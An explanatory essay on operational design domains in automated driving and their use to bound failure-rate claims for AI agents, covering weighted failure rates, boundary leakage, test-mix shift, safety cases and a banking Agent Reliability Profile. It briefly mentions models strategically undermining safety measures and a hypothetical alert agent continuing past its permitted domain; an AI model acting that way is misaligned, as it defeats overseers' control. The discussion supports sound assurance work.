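# Operational design domains as a precedent for limiting AI failure-rate claims to stated conditions

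## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. The term comes from automated driving. A driverless shuttle may run only on one campus, by day and below a certain speed. Its maker's safety claims then apply only to those conditions, not to a motorway at night.

The idea also interests companies and regulators that want to state how often an AI model misbehaves, because any such rate depends on how people use the model. A stated domain looks like a ready-made way to specify that use. Whether it can serve the same purpose for a model as for a shuttle depends a good deal on how it works on the road, where engineers have debated the details for more than a decade.

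### The definition and the levels

The standard definition of an operational design domain comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in aerospace, cars and commercial vehicles. The April 2021 edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, known as J3016, defines the domain as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The conditions may restrict weather, light, place or time of day. They may also require something to be present, such as clear lane markings, or absent, such as roadworks, and the list is open-ended. The first edition, issued in January 2014, instead used the term "driving mode", which SAE International later rejected because it left out many of the conditions that matter.

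J3016 sorts driving automation features into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how the work divides between person and machine. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving inside its domain but needs a person ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such person. Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has a limited domain, and only Level 5 has an unlimited one. "Unlimited" means that the system must cope wherever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could, though it may still pull over for a white-out or a flooded road. No system had reached Level 5 by the start of 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, so every automated vehicle now on the road has a limited domain.

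A feature's level and its domain are separate facts, and a buyer who knows only the level knows rather little about the feature. Level 4 shuttles have carried passengers around airports for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature that has to handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder job. SAE International therefore holds that an accurate description of a feature must give both its level and its domain. It also holds that each feature has exactly one domain, which can include many conditions. For example, a motorway feature that works in fair weather by day and by night has one domain that covers both. A car with several features can have several domains, one for each.

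### One domain, worked through

One example in J3016 is a driverless vehicle that operates only within a geographically defined military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. A map, a watch and a radar gun are enough to check these limits, but an engineer testing the vehicle needs to know much more about its operating conditions.

The British standards body BSI produced PAS 1883, a classification of the conditions that a domain might include. ISO, the international body, used that classification in ISO 34503, published as *Road Vehicles* (2023), which adds rules for writing out a domain. Both standards sort conditions under the same three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as zones, road types, junctions and signs, and also traffic lights and drawbridges, which change state without changing location. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles,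 light and the quality of data connections. Dynamic elements are whatever moves, including the automated vehicle itself.

The military base is a zone, which falls under scenery. Under ISO's rules, naming a zone includes everything inside it that the writer doesn't explicitly exclude. Our short sentence therefore commits the vehicle to every junction, slope and gravel track on the base, and to the stretch by the hangars where drivers reverse lorries without looking. If the vehicle cannot handle that stretch, the writer has to exclude it. Likewise, any broad heading includes all the standard subheadings under it, even those the text doesn't mention.

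Daylight is an environmental condition that is hard to specify because ISO requires an objective measure for each attribute, so "daylight" has to be defined by something like a light level or the angle of the sun. ISO's examples show the level of detail expected. If a system can manage only light rain, its domain should specify light rain, defined as less than 2.5 mm an hour. Conditions may also depend on one another, so a vehicle might have a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. A limit can include time, so that up to two minutes of heavy rain counts as inside the domain but a longer downpour does not.

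The 25 mph speed cap belongs with the dynamic elements. It is the only condition in the example that an engineer could use as written, because it already has a number and a unit.

The example doesn't mention weather, so whether a snowstorm at noon is inside the domain depends on how unmentioned conditions are treated. Standards writers have had to make a rule for this. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a concept paper from an association of car makers, suppliers and toolmakers, proposes a machine-readable language for domains, so that a computer can check whether a simulated scenario or a recorded drive falls inside one. Because software needs a rule for unmentioned conditions, the language has permissive and restrictive forms, which determine, roughly, whether those conditions count as inside or outside the domain. It also requires a yes-or-no boundary for every attribute on the underlying list.

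The list itself never closes. ASAM points out that PAS 1883 already conceded as much, and gives the reason: the world is an open context, and no one can specify every aspect of it beforehand. All that a writer can promise is completeness relative to some agreed list. ISO draws the practical consequence by giving the real place a name of its own, the "target operational domain", to keep it apart from the domain for which engineers built the system. The vehicle's domain is a specification. The base, with its potholes and its stray dogs, is a place, and in practice it will always contain something that the specification missed. (How often each thing turns up there is a further matter, the operational profile, which a bare list of permitted conditions leaves open.)

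### What happens at the edge

Conditions can always change in ways the specification doesn't cover, so much of the engineering deals with domain exit, the moment when conditions no longer fall within the stated domain. This can happen when dusk falls, rain gets heavier, or a crew starts digging up the road.

A Level 3 or Level 4 system must not engage outside its operational design domain. While driving, it compares current conditions with the written domain, and it must detect an approaching boundary early enough to respond. ISO lists the possible responses to an imminent exit: the system can ask a person to take over, switch to a reduced mode of operation, or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

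The automation level determines which of these happens. A Level 3 system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person in the driver's seat takes the wheel. The person may then drive on. As a last resort, if the person has fallen asleep, some vehicles stop in their lane and switch on the hazard lights. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if nobody takes over. For example, a motorway feature may alert a dozing passenger when the motorway ends, but it cannot depend on a response. In SAE International's examples, a minimal risk condition can mean moving to the shoulder, turning on the flashers and summoning help, or stopping in the current lane where nothing better is available. The vehicle may briefly travel outside its domain while reaching that condition.

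An automated driving feature can sometimes leave its operational design domain briefly without triggering a fallback. In one of SAE International's examples, a feature that needs visible lane markings comes to a short stretch where they have worn away. It relies on its digital map and the car ahead until the markings return, and asks the person to take over only when they later disappear for longer. The system itself determines when a change in conditions calls for a fallback, so the limits on its operation are less strict than the written domain suggests and are partly set by its software.

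Level 1 and 2 features also have operational design domains, but the driver decides when it is appropriate to use them. Crashes involving driver assistance have since raised doubts about this arrangement.

In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for car makers, Richard Hawkins of the University of York says the maker has to show that the vehicle operates safely inside the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing over to a driver or stopping. A safety claim that covers only operation inside the domain is incomplete. For example, if a vehicle limited to daylight cannot detect dusk, a perfect daytime record gives little assurance, because the vehicle will keep driving into the night.

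### Who writes the domain, and what it proves

SAE International assigns the choice of operational design domain to the manufacturer of the feature, and ISO leaves the exact boundary to the manufacturer's discretion. Technical limits usually determine the choice. In an example from Hawkins, if cameras work badly in low, bright sun, the domain has to mention lighting. SAE International adds in a footnote that a domain may also reflect revenue potential and strategies for managing risk.

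Hawkins advises a maker who cannot show that a vehicle is safe within its domain to consider restricting the domain further. This is sound engineering, but it also lets a maker rescue almost any safety claim by shrinking the domain until the claim comes true. Carmakers have a reason not to shrink it too far, because drivers quickly find out how small the domain is and the maker loses sales. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both brought Level 3 systems to market in Germany, where the manufacturer is liable while the system drives. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), these systems worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways, until recent changes raised the speed limit. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that regularly switched itself off. BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series this year. S&P Global blames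 cost and slow regulation as well as the narrow domain.

An operational design domain does not show how well a system performs within it. A vehicle "specifically designed to function" in daylight on a military base may function badly there. SAE International says explicitly that its taxonomy implies no judgment of how well any system performs. ISO writes more loosely, and at one point describes the domain as the conditions in which a system "can" drive safely, but it too treats the written domain as one input to a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a given use). The domain determines what the evidence must be about, but the evidence itself has to come from tests. ISO wants those tests to cover operation inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the right result may be a refusal to start.

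### From roads to conversations

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, which respond to text with text. They are general-purpose models, not built for any single task, so the same model can draft a letter, correct a tax form and write computer code. The developer is the company that trains the model, a deployer builds a service on top of it, and a user types the requests. One firm may be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

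Suppose a bank deploys such a model in the help window of its website. The bank writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that customers do not normally see. This one tells the model to answer questions about the bank's accounts, be polite and give no investment advice. The system prompt is part of the context, which is everything the model is given in use. The context also includes the customer's messages, the model's earlier replies and any document the customer pastes in. If the bank also lets the model look up balances and make transfers, the model becomes an agent, a language model that uses tools to take actions, often over many steps. Whatever the tools return is added to the context, and some of that text may come from a web page or an email written by someone with no connection to the bank.

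A rate claim is a statement that a system shows some unwanted behaviour at most so many times per unit of use. For example, "This model gives dangerous medical advice in no more than one conversation in 100,000" includes the behaviour and the unit but not the kind of conversation. That omission matters because customers asking about overdraft fees will get little medical advice of any sort, while people who come to the model with chest pains will get much more.

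The bank could try to fill the gap by defining a domain. Some limits are easy to write. It can cap the length of a conversation, restrict the languages, block attachments and list the tools that the model may use. A machine can check each of these exactly, as it can the 25 mph limit. A limit on subject is harder to check, because two careful people will apply a phrase like "questions about banking" differently, whereas a rain gauge gives much the same reading whoever holds it. For example, a customer who asks how to open an account that her violent husband cannot find is asking about banking, but also about her safety. The subject can also change during a conversation, because customers influence its direction with each message, while the shuttle's passengers do not determine the road it travels on.

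A road has a speed limit and a surface that anyone with the right instrument can measure. It is unclear which properties of a conversation could be used in the same way to define an operational design domain.

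## What a domain does to a claimed failure rate

Two identical shuttles, one in Bergen and one in Seville, may share a domain that includes dry roads and light rain. The Bergen shuttle will drive in far more rain, so the two can fail at different rates.

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago when they tried to state how often a program would fail. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, call a program's inputs and their relative frequencies its operational profile. They advise testers to pick cases in proportion to the profile, record how long the program runs between failures, and stop once the failure rate is low enough at the required confidence. The resulting claim holds only in what they call a "probabilistically defined environment". Testers may skip repetitive cases to find faults sooner, but they then see failures more often than customers will,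 so they have to correct the measured rate, by a factor of two in the article's worked project.

Counting a program's faults does not show how often it will fail. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. How often a fault causes a failure depends on how often users supply the input that triggers it, so two people running identical software can have quite different chances of failure. Zhao concludes that engineers should assess a language model's reliability for specified users and conditions of use.

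### One agent, three kinds of request

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles customers' typed requests. It answers questions about orders, pays refunds and changes account details such as email addresses. The agent fails when it serves the wrong person, for instance by sending a refund to a stranger or handing over someone else's account. The shop's domain permits only these three kinds of request. Suppose also that the shop knows how common each kind is and how often the agent fails on it.

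| Kind of request | Share of requests | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 requests of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 |
| Refunds | 19% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 |
| Account changes | 1% | 1 in 100 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 12.7 |

Out of 100,000 requests, 80,000 are order questions, and at one failure in 100,000 they produce 0.8 failures on average. The other rows work the same way. Every request belongs to exactly one kind, so the failures add up, and the general rule is a weighted sum:

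overall rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₘrₘ

Here p is the share of requests of a given kind, r is the failure rate for that kind, and m is the number of kinds. The shares make up the operational profile. The domain determines only which kinds appear in the sum.

Nearly four-fifths of the failures come from 1% of the requests. Suppose news of a data breach leads customers to update their details, and the mix becomes 80% order questions, 15% refunds and 5% account changes. The failure rate is then 0.8 + 1.5 + 50 = 52.3 per 100,000 requests, about four times as high. The agent and the domain are the same as before, and every request is still within the domain. The chance of handling 10,000 requests without a failure drops from about 28% to about 0.5%.

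Weighting errors by how often each kind of input is expected can also lower a failure rate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the weighted sum to programs that sort inputs into categories. They divided the possible inputs into small cells, estimated the error rate in each, and weighted it by how often inputs were expected to fall there. In a toy problem with 62,500 cells, weighting raised the average error from 0.30% to 0.49% because the errors clustered where inputs were common. For a program that reads handwritten digits, it lowered the figure from 10.7% to 3.7%.

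### Attaching probabilities to a domain

The obvious fix is to state in the domain itself how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) does this for automatic trains. Wiesbrock illustrates the idea with an imaginary program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. At Germany's actual ratio, which Wiesbrock puts at about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers' figures are correct for their samples, but neither is the accuracy a German customer would get.

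For the trains, he describes the domain as a structured list of attributes, such as track type, signals and weather, and models how likely each combination is. Because nobody could maintain a table of every combination, the modeller specifies how common each attribute is by itself and adds rules for how attributes depend on one another (there are no skiers in hot, dry regions, for example), and an algorithm computes the rest. The customer and developer can then agree on the mix of conditions before testing, so a promise of 99.9% accuracy has one meaning. Testers can also reuse old results by sorting them into the model's classes and reweighting them, but they then have to recalculate the statistical confidence.

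An average can still hide a bad result for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a requirement that a train miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. A system that misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million would just about meet it if the two groups were equally common. He therefore wants the requirement to hold for each group separately. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its average of 12.7 per 100,000 hides a higher failure rate for customers changing an email address.

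The share of each kind of case is harder to know for conversations than for trains. A railway has maps of its track and signals and can look up the weather. A shop that launches a new AI agent has no good source for its mix of conversations until usage data build up, and a small log gives only a rough estimate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each share a range. It assesses a system in which three models read official hazard statements for chemicals and vote on the result. Letting the share of one kind of chemical vary from 5% to 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, widened the range for the system's failure probability from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from how little the models had been tested.

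### Exclusions and leaks

The shop could lower its claimed failure rate by sending account changes to human staff and removing them from the domain. The agent would then handle only order questions and refunds, still in a ratio of 80 to 19, and the rate would fall to 2.7 failures per 100,000.

The exclusion reduces failures only if it stops the agent from making account changes. Suppose the shop merely adds a line to its terms of service, and customers keep asking for account changes and the agent keeps making them. There are still 12.7 failures per 100,000, but 10 of them now count as outside the domain. If a filter stops half of the account changes, the rate falls to about 7.7.

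Any leakage across the boundary follows the same rule. If L is the share of requests that fall outside the domain but reach the agent anyway, then:

total rate = (1 − L) × rate inside + L × rate outside

Suppose that 2% of requests fall outside the original domain's three permitted kinds, such as a customer asking for help with a court claim against the courier, and that the agent fails on 1% of those. Out of every 100,000 requests, there would be 12.4 failures inside the domain and 20 outside it, or about 32 in total. The 20 would remain even if the agent never failed inside the domain.

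The shop has to measure the 1% failure rate outside the domain used in that sum. If it has never tested its agent there, it cannot rule out that every stray request fails, in which case 2% leakage allows 2,000 failures per 100,000 requests. To claim one failure in 100,000 without such tests, the shop would have to keep stray requests below one in 100,000, even if the agent never failed inside the domain. This limit is a numerical version of Hawkins's advice to car makers that a safety claim must cover what the vehicle does at the boundary. "At most 12.7 failures per 100,000 within the domain" is still true of the leaky agent, but customers get 32 failures per 100,000 requests, and nobody else can calculate that rate unless the shop also publishes its leakage.

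### Testing on one mix and running on another

So far the shop has simply known its failure rates. In practice it has to estimate them, and for rare failures the usual evidence is a long run of tests in which nothing goes wrong. If the true rate is q, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of q at which a clean run would be only 5% likely, which is close to 3/n. A claim of one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. (The invented agent would probably fail this test, since it averages nearly four failures in 30,000 requests. Suppose that the shop buys a better one, which passes.)

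This calculation assumes that the tests follow the mix of cases the system meets in use. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked out how far the claim still holds when the tests don't follow that mix. They studied protection software, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when a reading such as temperature or pressure goes out of range. At the Sizewell B power station in England, testers ran such software through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. Some emergencies are much rarer than others, and nobody knows exactly how rare.

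In the shop's case, 30,000 trials in the original mix include only 300 account changes. If none of those 300 fail, they can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100 for account changes. While account changes make up 1% of requests, failures at that rate would add one failure per 10,000 requests overall, which is the rate the shop claims. Once they make up 5%, the same rate would add one failure per 2,000 requests. The other 29,700 trials don't reduce this uncertainty because they don't test account changes. Bishop and Povyakalo show that a safe approximation is to multiply the supportable failure rate by the largest ratio of any request type's share in use to its share in the tests, which here is five.

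The effect can be much larger for rarer kinds of emergency. In one example, 3,000 tests without a failure, covering five kinds of emergency, support a claim of one failure in 1,000, but only six of those tests cover one of the kinds. If that kind turns out to be ten percentage points more common than expected, the tests support a claim no better than 40 failures in 1,000.

A tester who can say roughly how far the mix might shift can fix this with relatively few extra tests. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 300 extra tests of the rare kind bring the figure back to 2.2 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests of every kind restores the original claim for any shift of up to ten percentage points. The shop could cover a rise in account changes from 1% to 5% by adding 1,200 account-change tests to its 30,000 tests. Zhao describes a related method, importance sampling, in which testers over-sample the cases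 likely to fail and then reweight the results to match actual use. This works only if they know how common each kind of case is in actual use.

### A claim that survives any mix

A deployer who knows nothing about the mix of requests can only bound the overall failure rate by the highest rate for any one kind, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest value. If the agent fails at most once in 10,000 on every kind of request, it fails at most once in 10,000 on any mixture of them, even on a day when every customer wants an account change.

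The tester therefore has to run the whole test separately on each kind. Showing with 95% confidence that a kind's failure rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or 90,000 for the shop's three kinds. The confidence level stays at 95% however many kinds there are, provided that the tester makes the claim only when no kind fails in testing. This is because a kind that fails too often will fail during its own 30,000 trials at least 95% of the time. A tester who wants to make separate claims for whichever kinds pass has more chances of being wrong and must hold each kind to a stricter standard, which takes about 123,000 trials in total for three kinds.

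A domain can have far more than three kinds. Ten topics, ten languages and ten bands of conversation length make 1,000 kinds, which need 30 million trials, or 99 million under the stricter standard. If the agent fails once in 100,000 trials on every kind, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, 30 million trials would still produce about 300 failures. A rule that allows no failures would therefore reject the agent almost every time. A workable rule would have to allow a few failures in each kind, which would take even more trials.

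For conventional software, a failure bound can sometimes be recalculated for a new pattern of use. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, did this using how often the program runs each segment of its code, and in some cases found a maximum failure rate that holds for any pattern of use. The method needs a program that runs some segments more or less often as its use changes. A language model runs largely the same calculations whether it is handling a refund or writing a poem, so it is hard to see what would serve as the segments.

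### What the trials have to be like

All these trial counts depend on assumptions that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, states for the kind of test used on nuclear software. One is that the trials are independent. This is reasonable for reactor protection software, which starts from the same state after every shutdown, but less so when a tester reaches 30,000 trials by rewording a few hundred prompts.

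In their chemical study, Tunctürk and colleagues ran three models ten times on each of nine substances and got 267 usable answers. Runs on the same substance tend to have the same outcome, and all seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures came from a single substance. So they put the effective number of trials between 9 and 267. When they counted substances instead of runs, the upper end of the range for the best model's failure probability rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

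The standard also requires a reliable way to detect failures. It is easy to see whether a reactor has shut down, but much harder to see whether a polite, well-written reply went to the wrong person. If the shop's checks catch only half of the agent's failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures support, at best, a claim of one failure in 5,000.

The any-mix claim also requires the risk to be uniform within each kind. Suppose a tenth of account changes are changes of email address, and the agent fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. The average failure rate for account changes is then 1 in 100, as in the table. If email changes grow to three-tenths of account changes, the average becomes 3 in 100 and the overall rate rises from 12.7 to 32.7 per 100,000, although the shares in the table have not changed. Testing each kind separately therefore protects only against shifts between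 kinds.

Wiesbrock proposes splitting classes until the failure rate is likely to be equal across everything in a class. He concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically, and settles for classes as fine as is practical. Each split also adds another class to test. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features that describe an input. As a compromise, they suggested testing the most heavily used cells until they cover, say, 99% of use, and assuming the worst about the rest. Under that assumption the untested 1% could fail every time, so the tester cannot claim a failure rate below one in 100. To claim one in 10,000, the tested cells would have to cover at least 99.99% of what customers ask.

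## The view that every claim should be tied to a stated use

An online shop can list what its agent is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot, because deployers and users decide what to do with the model after it is finished. Some safety engineers conclude that nobody should make a safety claim about such a model as a whole. They would tie each claim to one stated use and argue for it again whenever the use changes.

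### The argument from aviation

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, is an early statement of this position. AI researchers often call a system safe if it does what people want, but Heidy Khlaaf classes that as meeting a requirement. Safety in the engineer's sense concerns harm to others, including harm from a system that works exactly as its makers intended. For example, a driverless car is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. Her matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. An engineer can choose that limit only because she knows that the system is a car with other traffic beside it.

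Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and both depend on the use. A wrong answer about a mole is harmless in a pub quiz but may lead to a patient's death in a clinic. Khlaaf adds that a risk common to several applications can have a different source and different consequences in each. A general-purpose model therefore needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She calls assessing the model without an operating envelope "intractable" because it has so many applications, each with its own risks.

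Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. She thinks it would be unproductive to presume that evaluators must learn to judge a model on every conceivable task before they can start with one use.

The comparison supports a slightly looser rule than hers. A certified airliner may carry passengers or freight to any suitable airport, and the airline needs no new type certificate when the cargo changes. This works because limits on weight, speed and altitude cover most of what keeps an aeroplane in the air, whatever it carries. Nobody has a similarly short list of limits for a language model, so naming the use is the obvious substitute until someone finds one.

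### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf proposes adapting the operational design domain from driving by giving it categories that suit AI. The last column below shows whether each category passes the car engineer's test, which is whether a deployer could check the condition while the system is running.

| Category | What Khlaaf lists under it | Checkable in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 17 fields, such as health, law and marketing | Partly. The deployer chooses the field, but a user can stray from it |
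| Users | End users, people whose data the system holds, data labellers, and nine roles for a human supervisor | Partly. A login can confirm a user's role, but many of those listed never touch the running system |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise: sensors, training data, the model, software, interfaces | Partly. Software can check inputs and interfaces, but training data is fixed before launch |
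| Protected characteristics | Age, race, religion, disability, language and others | Mostly not. It is a list of people whom the system might harm unfairly |
| Assets | Data, money, computing power, staff | No. It is a list of things that somebody might lose |

The first three categories partly describe operating conditions, while the last two are reminders of harms to consider. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a company trains a program to recognise skin cancer on images that include too few patients with darker skin. She enters this as a hazard, with human health as the application, the end user as the user, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic. The effect is that the program misses more cancers in those patients.

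A maker could treat race as an operating condition and write "light skin only" into the domain, as a car maker writes "light rain only". The failure rate inside the domain would fall, but the clinic's program would turn patients away by skin colour. Khlaaf's category is instead meant to make an assessor ask whom the system fails. Her taxonomy is therefore mainly a checklist for finding hazards. She presents it as such, concentrating on risk assessment and inviting deployers to add their own categories. A deployer who wanted a boundary that software could enforce would have to add limits, such as on conversation length and the tools available.

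Her method also has no way to estimate the likelihood it requires for each hazard. She leaves this outside her scope on the grounds that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Deployers can use her table to find the hazards of a given use, but they need another method to estimate how often each will occur.

### Where an acceptable rate comes from

People who hold this view think that safety claims need numbers. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) criticise AI companies for making claims without them. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, and their main subject is military AI. One claim they criticise, drawn from company safety frameworks, is that models will not autonomously try to "strategically undermine our safety measures". They object that the companies give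 no threshold for this and do not define "undermine" or "autonomously". They also object that companies use the term "safety case" for arguments about a model in general, when engineers have always used it for an argument about a specific application in a defined environment.

In Khlaaf and Myers West's account of established practice, a society first decides how much risk it will accept from a technology. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be the risk people accept in daily life. Engineers then set targets for individual safety functions. At safety integrity level 1, the lowest of four, a function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at level 4, 0.001% to 0.01%. (The shop's hoped-for rate of one failure in 10,000 would be on the boundary between levels 3 and 4.) A safety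 case is written only after that, to show that the system meets its target. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse Google DeepMind of reversing this order by deriving the target from the safety case.

They also give an example of what a general score can miss. Researchers have found that language models are less accurate in Arabic than in English. According to press reports they cite, the Israeli military nevertheless used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza. A commander could not infer the error rate in that job from a good average on standard tests.

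This position is in tension with Khlaaf's 2023 claim that the failures of machine-learning models "cannot be quantified" the way engineers quantify those of control systems. If that is still right, nobody can show that a language model meets a numerical threshold for any use, stated or not. Khlaaf and Myers West seem content with that result for weapons and military decisions, where they think proper standards would rule out many AI systems. It is not much help to a bank or a shop, which will probably deploy the model anyway.

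Engineers at the University of York are more hopeful that a stated use can yield numbers. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a template for a whole safety case. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The template starts with an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk, moves to an argument about the complete system, and ends with arguments about the AI models inside it. The second argument has to show that the system is safe both inside and outside its defined operating context, as Hawkins asks of car makers. The engineers then list the hazards of that context and derive safety requirements from them.

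One of their examples is a satellite that carries a neural network to spot wildfires and alert the emergency services. To guard against missed fires, the system has to identify 95% of the active wildfires it photographs in the area of interest, place each within 200 metres of its true location, and raise the alarm within three hours of the fire's start. To limit how often crews are sent to fires that do not exist, the engineers required the system to do no worse than the service crews already use, which averages 52 false alarms a month. Someone evaluating an image-recognition model with no stated use would have no basis for setting these figures.

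The use also determines what counts as a failure. Another York example is a program that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can be dangerous. Doctors had made such a change in 3% of cases, while the program recommended one in 35% of the same cases. After the engineers penalised abrupt changes and retrained the program, its rate fell to 8%. There would have been no reason to count these changes without knowing that the program was meant for intensive care.

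Stating a use accurately takes some work. Under the rules in intensive care, nurses should have a written prescription before they give a drug by drip. In an emergency, though, a doctor may tell them to give the drug before the prescription is written. An engineer who took the domain from the rule book would leave out some of the most urgent cases, so Habli and colleagues recommend studying what staff really do before automating any of their work.

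### The Agent Reliability Profile

The most detailed attempt to turn this view into a document that a company could fill in comes from banking. It is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft that Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues circulated in September 2026. Michael Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. Several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a consortium that began by comparing the speed of AI hardware and software. Hsu and his co-authors argue that banks, their suppliers and their regulators have no common way to describe what an agent may do. The gap widened in April 2026, when the US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk.

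The Agent Reliability Profile records one agent's limits and the evidence that it keeps to them. It is unrelated to an operational profile. Each Profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular version of a model with its surrounding software, tools, passwords and permissions, the place where it runs and the person accountable for it, all at a stated time. Hsu and colleagues chose this unit because the same product poses a different risk when it has read-only access to test data than when it has access to live accounts. A supplier's test results can support a Profile but cannot replace it.

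The bank claims that the agent works reliably within an operating boundary. For a deployment D, the draft writes the boundary as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the sets of permitted and prohibited actions, and C the controls around the agent. The full Profile is then

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

which adds the evidence E, a set of pass-or-fail conditions F called floors, the rules V for how long the claim lasts, and identifying details I, such as the issuer and signatures.

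The domain is only one of the four parts of the boundary. Hsu and colleagues took the idea from driving but thought it insufficient by itself, because an agent can do far more kinds of things than a car can. An agent may need limits on what it does with a customer's money, for example, which J3016 has no reason to cover.

The autonomy tiers, adapted from the SAE levels and other schemes, run from T0 to T4. A T0 agent only reads or suggests. A T2 agent carries out a task of several steps, and a person approves every action that matters. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. Nobody approves a T4 agent's actions beforehand, so the system has to bring itself to a safe state if something goes wrong, much as a Level 4 vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition. Actions fall into twelve classes, ordered by how hard they are to undo, from reading a file to moving funds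 and creating further agents. The catalogue of 55 controls includes spending caps and a tested kill switch.

Other groups have proposed much the same structure. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" of permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties and regulatory rules, and proposes a certificate that ties one version of an agent to its test evidence. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents and robots, adds that a domain should cover what is allowed as well as what is possible. For example, a robot may be able to navigate a crowded hospital corridor at hours when hospital policy forbids it. Under this proposal, all later guarantees lapse once the robot leaves its domain, even if it can still drive well there.

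### A sample claim

Hsu and colleagues give a sample Profile for an agent that helps a bank look for financial crime. The bank's monitoring software flags suspicious transactions, and the agent does the first round of work on the alerts.

| Part of the boundary | The alert agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier (T) | T2: an analyst approves every recommendation |
| Domain (O) | Alerts on retail customers, for two patterns only: structuring and rapid movement of funds |
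| Permitted actions (A⁺) | Read case data, analyse it, draft a narrative, recommend an outcome |
| Prohibited actions (A⁻) | Close a case, file a report with the authorities, contact the customer or anyone outside the bank, freeze an account, share data outside the case |
| Controls (C) | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record of each run that preserves the evidence |

Structuring means splitting a sum of cash into deposits small enough to avoid an automatic report to the authorities. Suppose an alert shows a customer making four such deposits in a week. The agent reads the account history, drafts an explanation and recommends that the bank investigate. An analyst reads the draft and decides whether the bank should.

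Each part of the claim can turn out to be false. If the bank's logs show that analysts approve every recommendation within three seconds and never change a word, the agent is working at T3 regardless of its settings, and the T2 claim is false. Hsu and colleagues suggest catching this by slipping wrong but harmless recommendations into the queue, counting how many the analysts notice, and blocking any they approve.

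Next, suppose the four deposits lead to a chain of shell companies abroad. The sample claim excludes shell structures, so the agent should recognise that it has left its domain and hand the case over. If it carries on, the domain claim fails. ISO makes the same demand of a vehicle at dusk, but a light meter can detect dusk, whereas the agent or some other software has to recognise shell companies from the case file.

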